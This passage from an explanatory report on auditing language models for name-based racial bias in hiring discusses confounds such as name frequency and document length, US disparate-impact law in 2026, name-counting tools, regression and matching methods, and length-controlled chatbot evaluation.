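| White | 0% | 0% | 3.95 | 4.60 |
| Black | 56% | 0% | 3.01 | 4.89 |
| Hispanic | Not reported | 95% | 3.95 | 4.74 |

Race, perceived status and familiarity are clearly correlated across the Black and White names. Matching names on familiarity alone would not isolate race, because the Hispanic names were exactly as familiar as the White names, but the volunteers nearly always thought they belonged to people born abroad. *AgentFairBench* therefore treats any disparity it finds as a response to everything a name conveys, and does not interpret its Hispanic results as effects of race.

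The volunteers were acquaintances or other recruits of the researchers, not a representative sample, and ten people's familiarity with a name is a poor substitute for its frequency in a corpus. Language models may also associate the names with different traits than the volunteers did. When the researchers asked four models the same questions, one classified 93 percent of the Black names as lower status and another classified none of them that way. The models' answers agreed on race, so the other traits associated with race seem to depend on the model. Even these answers only show how a model describes a name on its own, which may not be what affects its decision about a full profile.

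The benchmark's hiring results show that such differences can hide an effect as well as create one. In the four hiring tests with a significant difference between groups, White men's names scored lowest, and the highest and lowest groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. If the models favoured familiar or high-status names, White men should have had an advantage. Unequal familiarity is therefore an unlikely cause, and the gap might have been larger if the names had been equally familiar. Ease of pronunciation fits the result better, since White men's names were harder to pronounce than most. But when the researchers dropped the names with the surname Schroeder, which included the hardest name to pronounce, White men still scored lowest in three of the four tests, and the effect grew in two.

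### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law makes a similar distinction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against people "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In a disparate-treatment case, an employee claims that the employer intentionally treated people differently for one of these reasons. In a disparate-impact case, the employee claims that a practice, even one that is neutral on its face, puts one group at a disadvantage without an adequate business reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991.

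The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The employee must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

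The 4-point gap in the invented example is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, because it remains when names are equally common. But it describes the model's behaviour, and a court would also want to know what the employer intended. The full 10-point gap is closer to disparate impact. It gives a selection ratio of 48/58, or 83 percent, and regulators treat a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign. At equal frequency, the ratio is 93 percent for common names and 92 percent for rare ones, so an audit that removed the effect of frequency would make the system look much safer by this standard.

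Neither figure would replace an audit of actual applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, with published selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. *AgentFairBench* describes its tests as a screen before deployment, which cannot establish that an employer complies with the law.

### The law in late 2026

Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims, but the federal government has largely turned against them. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give them lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. The office argued that liability for unequal outcomes alone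 pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection procedures are related to the job.

The opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts. As the law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), employees can still sue, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. The firm also summarizes a rebuttal by former EEOC leaders, who argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its original text forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They call disparate impact one of the few legal safeguards against unjustified barriers in automated hiring.

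The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 rules that contain the 80 percent standard. By October 2026 it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of early December, it did not appear to have finalized the withdrawal.

A model's response to rare names would test the two readings of Title VII. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Name frequency plainly does not. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's reading allows for liability when a practice is arbitrary and has no plausible relation to the job. Much could depend on whether a court defined the practice as scoring résumés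 with a language model, which has an obvious business purpose, or as scoring applicants partly on how common their names are, which has none.

An employee could also propose the obvious alternative of removing the names before the model scores the résumés. In the invented example, this would eliminate both the 4 points and the 6, so the employer would not need to separate the effect of race from that of frequency. It might not eliminate every racial difference on real applications, since the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested could often infer an applicant's race without a name.

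## How do evaluators control for name frequency and document length?

Evaluators control for name frequency mainly when they choose the names, and for document length when they prepare the documents. They can adjust for remaining differences with a regression, but only if they have enough names. Scrambling the training text isolates the effect of frequency in small embedding models, but it is not practical for someone testing a finished language model.

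The steps below suit an audit of whether a model responds to race or gender when names are equally common. No published hiring audit appears to follow all of them.

### Counting the names

Evaluators first count each candidate name in a large body of text. Wilson and Caliskan used infini-gram, a public search tool that *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "Latisha" are therefore next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last.

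The developer of several OLMo models publishes their training text, and infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists that text among its collections. An auditor of one of those models can therefore count names in the text the model was trained on.

The count depends on how the tool searches. infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word, not the letter. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* describes a related tool that covers web pages from January to July 2025 but matches characters, so a search for "Ann" also counts "Anna" and "Annual". Adding a surname to the search avoids most of these false matches. With infini-gram, searching for a phrase is also safer than searching for two words near each other. If either word has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates how often they occur together instead of counting exactly, and the estimate can be zero even for two common words.

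The auditor must also handle first names that double as ordinary words, places or surnames. The simplest solution is to drop names such as May, Hope, Kenya and Jackson. Another is to count how often each first name appears with each of several dozen common surnames and take the median, so that one famous person has little influence.

An auditor who wants to keep an ambiguous name can read a sample of its occurrences and estimate how many refer to a person. The sample has to be random, because the first hundred entries in a suffix array have similar text after the name. Suppose that 2 of 100 sampled occurrences of "Kenya" are first names. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 7.0 percent, or about 50,000 to 1.5 million of the name's 21.3 million occurrences in Wilson and Caliskan's corpus. That range is too wide for matching, so dropping the name is usually better.

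### When the training data are secret

A public text collection can be a good substitute for a model's undisclosed training data even if it is much smaller, because only the relative frequency of names matters. If every name occurs half as often in the public text, the logarithm of each name's count shifts by the same amount, and the difference between groups stays the same. Only errors that vary from name to name can change that difference.

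Such errors leave part of the frequency effect in the results. Let β be the change in score for a tenfold increase in frequency, and D the difference between the groups' average log frequencies. Let λ be the share of the variation in the counts within each group that reflects true frequency. If the errors are random, a regression that controls for the counts still leaves a false gap of

β × D × (1 − λ)

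With β = 0.02, D = 1 and λ = 0.8, the false gap is 0.004, a fifth of the original 0.02. Matching on the same counts leaves a false gap of similar size. Auditors can roughly estimate λ by counting the names in two or three collections and checking how well the counts agree, although collections that draw on the same web pages will share some errors.

If the model's weights are public, evaluators may be able to estimate name frequency from its internal representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) trained a regression to predict how often terms such as "The Beatles" occur in a model's training data from the model's representations of facts about them. The regression also worked on a second model without any counts from that model's data. The method relies on factual relations, such as the one between John Lennon and his band, and most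 first names have no such facts attached, so an auditor would first have to test it on names with known counts.

### Matching on the logarithm of frequency

Evaluators should match names on the logarithm of frequency, because ratios matter more than differences. In Wilson and Caliskan's exact set, Daniel is 0.5 percent more frequent than Jackson, a difference of about 226,000 occurrences. Wilbert is 35 percent more frequent than Dewayne, though they differ by only 57,000 occurrences.

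A reasonable rule is to accept a pair only if

|log₁₀(frequency of name 1) − log₁₀(frequency of name 2)| ≤ 0.1

which allows one name to be up to 1.26 times as frequent as the other. If a tenfold increase changes the score by 0.02, the remaining difference can produce a false gap of at most 0.002.

Wilson and Caliskan state no tolerance of their own. When the names are paired in the order of their appendix, 39 of the 40 exactly matched White names meet this one against the Black men's names, all except Wilbert. None of the twenty pairs of White and Black women's names would meet it. Even in the closest pair, Daisy is 2.2 times as frequent as Chandra. Auditors who want to compare White women with Black women need to match those two groups directly, instead of matching both to the Black men.

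The auditor should then run every name through each audited model's tokenizer and compare the groups' token counts. Each name should be entered as it will appear in the text, since a name at the very start of a résumé may split into different tokens than the same name after a space.

Evaluators can also choose names that span a wide range of frequencies within each group, while keeping the distributions similar across groups. If all the names are about equally common, the audit can't show whether frequency affects the results.

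### What matching can unbalance

Some of the White names rare enough to match distinctively Black ones have gone out of fashion. Wilson and Caliskan's twenty exactly matched White women's names include Mildred, Virginia, Lillian and Ethel, which were all popular in the 1910s. The Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1910s* ranks Mildred sixth among girls' names for that decade, when about one girl in 69 received it. HuffPost's *These Were the Most Popular Baby Names in the 1910s* (2019), which reproduces the ranking, lists Virginia tenth, Lillian fifteenth and Ethel twenty-second. Wilbert probably belongs to the same period.

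Many of the Black names suggest a much younger person. Twelve of the forty, including Latoya, Tamika and Jermaine, are also on Bertrand and Mullainathan's list, which uses names given to babies born between 1974 and 1979. A model could therefore respond to a difference in apparent age between Mildred and Latoya, even though the audit is about race.

The imbalance is only partial, because the exact set also includes Brittany, Danielle and Courtney, and the proportional set includes Ruth and Anna, which ranked fifth and seventh in the 1910s. A high rank in one decade is also not enough to tie a name to that era. HuffPost calls Mildred old-fashioned but Elizabeth a timeless classic, so an auditor should compare a name's popularity across several decades.

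Social class is harder to balance. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested whether three models recommended different New York apartments to people with White and Black names, using 32 names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list. Earlier research had sorted such names by mothers' education, separately for each race. Eleven of the 18 White names were in the top quarter for their race, but none of the 14 Black names were.

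Lo found almost no differences between the groups and argues that the imbalance makes this result stronger, because it should have widened the gap if models favour both White names and high-status names. But Gao and colleagues found that some recent models favour Black names. In such a model, that preference could cancel out a preference for high-status names, and the audit would miss both.

Matching names on every attribute at once quickly leaves few candidates. Suppose an auditor has 200 White names and needs a match for one Black name. If a tenth of them are close enough in frequency, half of those have the same token count, a fifth of those were popular in the same decade, and a quarter of those suggest the same social class, the expected number of matches is 0.5.

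### When groups share few names of equal frequency

Seven of Wilson and Caliskan's twenty Black women's names, from Tanisha down to Latisha, are rarer than every White name in the study, so they can't be matched on frequency with any of those White names.

Evaluators can keep only the names whose frequencies fall in the range both groups share. This makes the comparison fair, but the result no longer covers the rarest names, which may be the ones a model treats worst. Evaluators can also match one White name with several Black names, but the audit then depends more heavily on a few reused White names.

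Varying the surname gives auditors more ways to match names on frequency, because a less common surname makes the full name rarer. But surnames can also signal race, and it is unclear whether models respond to the frequency of the full name or of the first name.

A regression can also extend the trend from common names to rare ones. This assumes that frequency has the same effect in both demographic groups, even at frequencies where one group has no names. Auditors should at least check that the trends agree where the groups overlap. Testing only whether frequency matters doesn't require overlap, because auditors can compare common Black names with rare ones.

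### A regression for names and documents

When matching leaves differences, an auditor can model the score of document j under name i as

score(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ × Blackᵢ + β₂ × log₁₀(frequencyᵢ) + β₃ × tokensᵢ + β₄ × lengthⱼ + β₅ × (Blackᵢ × lengthⱼ) + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Blackᵢ is 1 for a Black name and 0 for a White one, tokensᵢ is the name's token count, and lengthⱼ is the document's length minus the average length. β₁ is therefore the racial gap between names with the same frequency and token count in a document of average length. β₅ measures how that gap changes with document length.

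For example, suppose the average résumé has 500 words, length is measured from that average in hundreds of words, β₁ = −2 points and β₅ = 0.3. The gap is then −2 + 0.3 × (−2) = −2.6 points in a résumé of 300 words, and −2 + 0.3 × 4 = −0.8 points in one of 900 words. The gap shrinks as résumés get longer, as it would if length diluted the name's effect. Dilution may not follow a straight line, so the logarithm of length is also worth trying.

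The terms uᵢ and vⱼ are random effects. Each name has its own uᵢ, which covers everything about the name that the other terms leave out, such as its spelling or a famous person who has it. Each document has its own vⱼ, which covers the document's quality. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is whatever remains. For a yes-or-no decision, the same terms predict the log-odds of a yes.

The coefficient β₂ excludes any effect that frequency has through tokenization, because the regression already holds token count fixed. β₁ estimates a single racial gap for all names, so an auditor who suspects that the gap differs between common and rare names should add a term for race times log frequency. If the long and short résumés come from different people, β₅ may reflect their experience instead of length. To avoid this, the auditor needs long and short versions of the same résumé.

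### Why a million prompts with forty names are still forty names

Each name has only one frequency and one associated race. Running the same forty names through more prompts therefore measures each name's score more precisely, but provides no new information about how scores relate to frequency or race across names.

Suppose there are n names in each group and m prompts for each name. If σᵤ is the standard deviation of the name effects and σₑ that of the remaining noise, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

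√[ (2/n) × (σᵤ² + σₑ²/m) ]

As m grows, the second term disappears, but the first stays the same. The table uses σᵤ = 0.1 and σₑ = 1.

| Names in total | Prompts per name | Prompts in total | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.032 |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 0.022 |

Ten thousand prompts with 400 names give a more precise result than a million prompts with 40. Treating the million prompts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.002 in the third row, which is one-sixteenth of the correct value.

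The effect of frequency is harder still to estimate. With unlimited prompts, its standard error is about σᵤ / (s × √N), where N is the total number of names and s is the standard deviation of log₁₀ frequency within the groups. For 40 names with s = 0.5, this is again 0.032. Evaluators then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.09 for each tenfold increase in frequency. Doubling s halves the size of the effect they can detect with that probability.

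Kong's results show how much the treatment of repeated names can matter. In one dataset, the difference between cross-race and within-race swaps had a p-value of 0.049 when the analysis grouped the errors by name pair, and below 0.001 when it grouped them by profession. Even 0.049 may be too low, because the same names recur in many pairs.

Random effects for names can also be difficult to fit. Vohra and Ravikiran found that adding four times as much data to one test made the confidence interval five times wider, because the regression had assigned the variation to the name term, which overlapped almost completely with race. They replaced the random effects with a method that groups errors by the set of candidates the model ranked together. The new intervals were sensible, but they do not include the uncertainty from choosing those forty names. This omission probably matters little in this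 audit, because the names differed so little.

A simpler check is to repeat the analysis with one name left out each time. Vohra and Ravikiran found that removing any single name changed their main results by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. In the pain study, the same check would have shown Greg Baker's effect on the result.

Lo set a stricter rule in advance not to interpret a difference between groups if names within a group varied by about as much. This guards against mistaking a few odd names for a group effect, but it can also reject a real effect, so the standard error is the better guide. With 200 names per group and σᵤ = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 is half the typical difference between a name and its group's average, yet it is about five standard errors from zero.

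### Controlling for length

The best control for document length is to pair every name with every document. This control fails if any pairs are missing, and it does not prevent dilution.

A schedule that doesn't pair every name with every application can undo this control without anyone noticing. Suppose an auditor has 12 applications and 40 names and works through both lists in order, restarting each when it ends. Because 12 and 40 are both multiples of 4, the first application receives only the first name and every fourth name after it. If the list of names rotates through four races, that application always has an applicant of the same race. Such a shared factor caused the false gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's side test of wording. They fixed it by giving every application the same number of names from each group.

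When a line of text signals the group, the auditor can choose lines of equal length, but length and content are often connected. In Tan and colleagues' résumés, versions suggesting a White applicant always listed three languages, while most of those suggesting a Malay applicant listed two. Adding a third language would equalize the length but also give the applicant another skill.

Evaluators can add neutral filler to a shorter document to match the length of a longer one. Tan and colleagues instead left the section out of the résumés without group signals, because almost any language, activity or hobby suggests something about a person's background. Filler with no content at all causes a different problem in search models, where Fayyaz and colleagues found that unrelated text lowers a document's score.

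Truncation shortens documents that exceed a set limit. A high limit, such as Wilson and Caliskan's 1,300 tokens, affects only the longest documents, and the rest still differ in length. To make all documents the same length, the auditor has to cut them to the length of the shortest or discard any shorter than the limit. Truncation also removes the end of a document, which in a résumé may be the applicant's education or earliest jobs.

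Finally, an auditor can report the results separately for short, medium and long documents. This requires no assumption about how the results vary with length, but each band has fewer documents. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared medical language models with the models they were built from. One model won 75.3 percent of all its comparisons but only 59.5 percent of those where the two answers had similar lengths, so length explained part of its success. For four other models, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length. The margin of error on a win rate is about 14 percentage points with 50 questions and about 40 with 6.

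### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and its successors

The best-known regression adjustment for length comes from tests of chatbot quality. AlpacaEval gives two models the same 805 instructions and has a third model judge which answer is better. The judge tended to pick longer answers, so developers could raise their models' scores by making the answers wordier.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. They modelled the log-odds that model m beats the comparison model b on instruction x as

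(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh[(length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / SD] + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the difference in quality between the models, and the last accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The middle term is the effect of length, where SD is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off at 1, so extra length matters less and less. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the middle term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

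For example, suppose two models are equally good, φ = 1, and m's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) = 0.76, the judge prefers m's answer 68 percent of the time. Setting the length term to zero brings this back to 50 percent.

The adjustment made the win rate less sensitive to length. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, its original win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correlation with rankings by human users rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

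Dubois and colleagues also anticipated that a developer could cheat by cutting off the answers to questions the model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the low scores to length and correct for them. The researchers therefore limited the size of the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

Auditors could use the same idea by setting the difference in log frequency between the groups to zero. But the effect of frequency would be harder to estimate, because each name has only one frequency, while a chatbot writes answers of many lengths, which lets the regression estimate the effect of length within a single model. Auditors also have no equivalent of the human rankings to show whether the adjusted gap is more accurate than the original.

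*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *SP^2DPO* (2026) still report length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark, includes length in the calculation that turns wins and losses into scores. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), this adjustment lowered a newly trained model's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30, with the same answers and judgements.

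Other work has examined whether a preference for length is a bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested whether models that act as judges favour their own answers, and included a separate length term for each judge. Longer answers got higher ratings, but this association nearly disappeared once the regression included human ratings of the same answers. The estimates of favouritism hardly changed.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) instead varied length experimentally, pairing some answers with expanded versions and some complete answers with truncated ones. A judge that favors length alone should choose the longer answer in both cases, while one that responds to quality should reject the padding but still prefer the complete answer. An auditor could do the same with résumés by making one version wordier without adding facts and another shorter by removing some facts.

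### What an audit should report

Auditors should publish every name with its intended group, its frequency and its token count in each model. Wilson and Caliskan published all of this except the token counts. Auditors should also identify the exact text collection they used to measure name frequency. Wilson and Caliskan used a version of Dolma with 3.1 trillion tokens, but infini-gram now lists one with 2.6 trillion, so repeating their searches may give different numbers.

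The report should also list the names the auditor rejected and explain why. Lo dropped four Black names because earlier research had supposedly found them unusual in social class. Lo later checked the source and found no basis for excluding two of them, Kenya and Tremayne, and saw that two names from the lowest class group had been kept. Readers could evaluate the mistake only because Lo disclosed it.

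The most useful result to publish is the outcome for every combination of name and document. Others can then drop a name, match on a different count or fit another regression without paying for new requests to the models. The report should give the gap before and after adjusting for frequency, the variation between names within each group, and the range of document lengths in each group. It should also state which comparisons the auditor planned before seeing the data.

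An audit that finds no difference should also report the smallest difference it could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran do this for each outcome. In hiring, for example, their standard error was 0.023 points on the five-point scale, so they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.064 points. They also added artificial differences of known size to the rankings of patients and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a difference of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The confidence interval for the last estimate ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test could not distinguish a difference of 0.10 from none.
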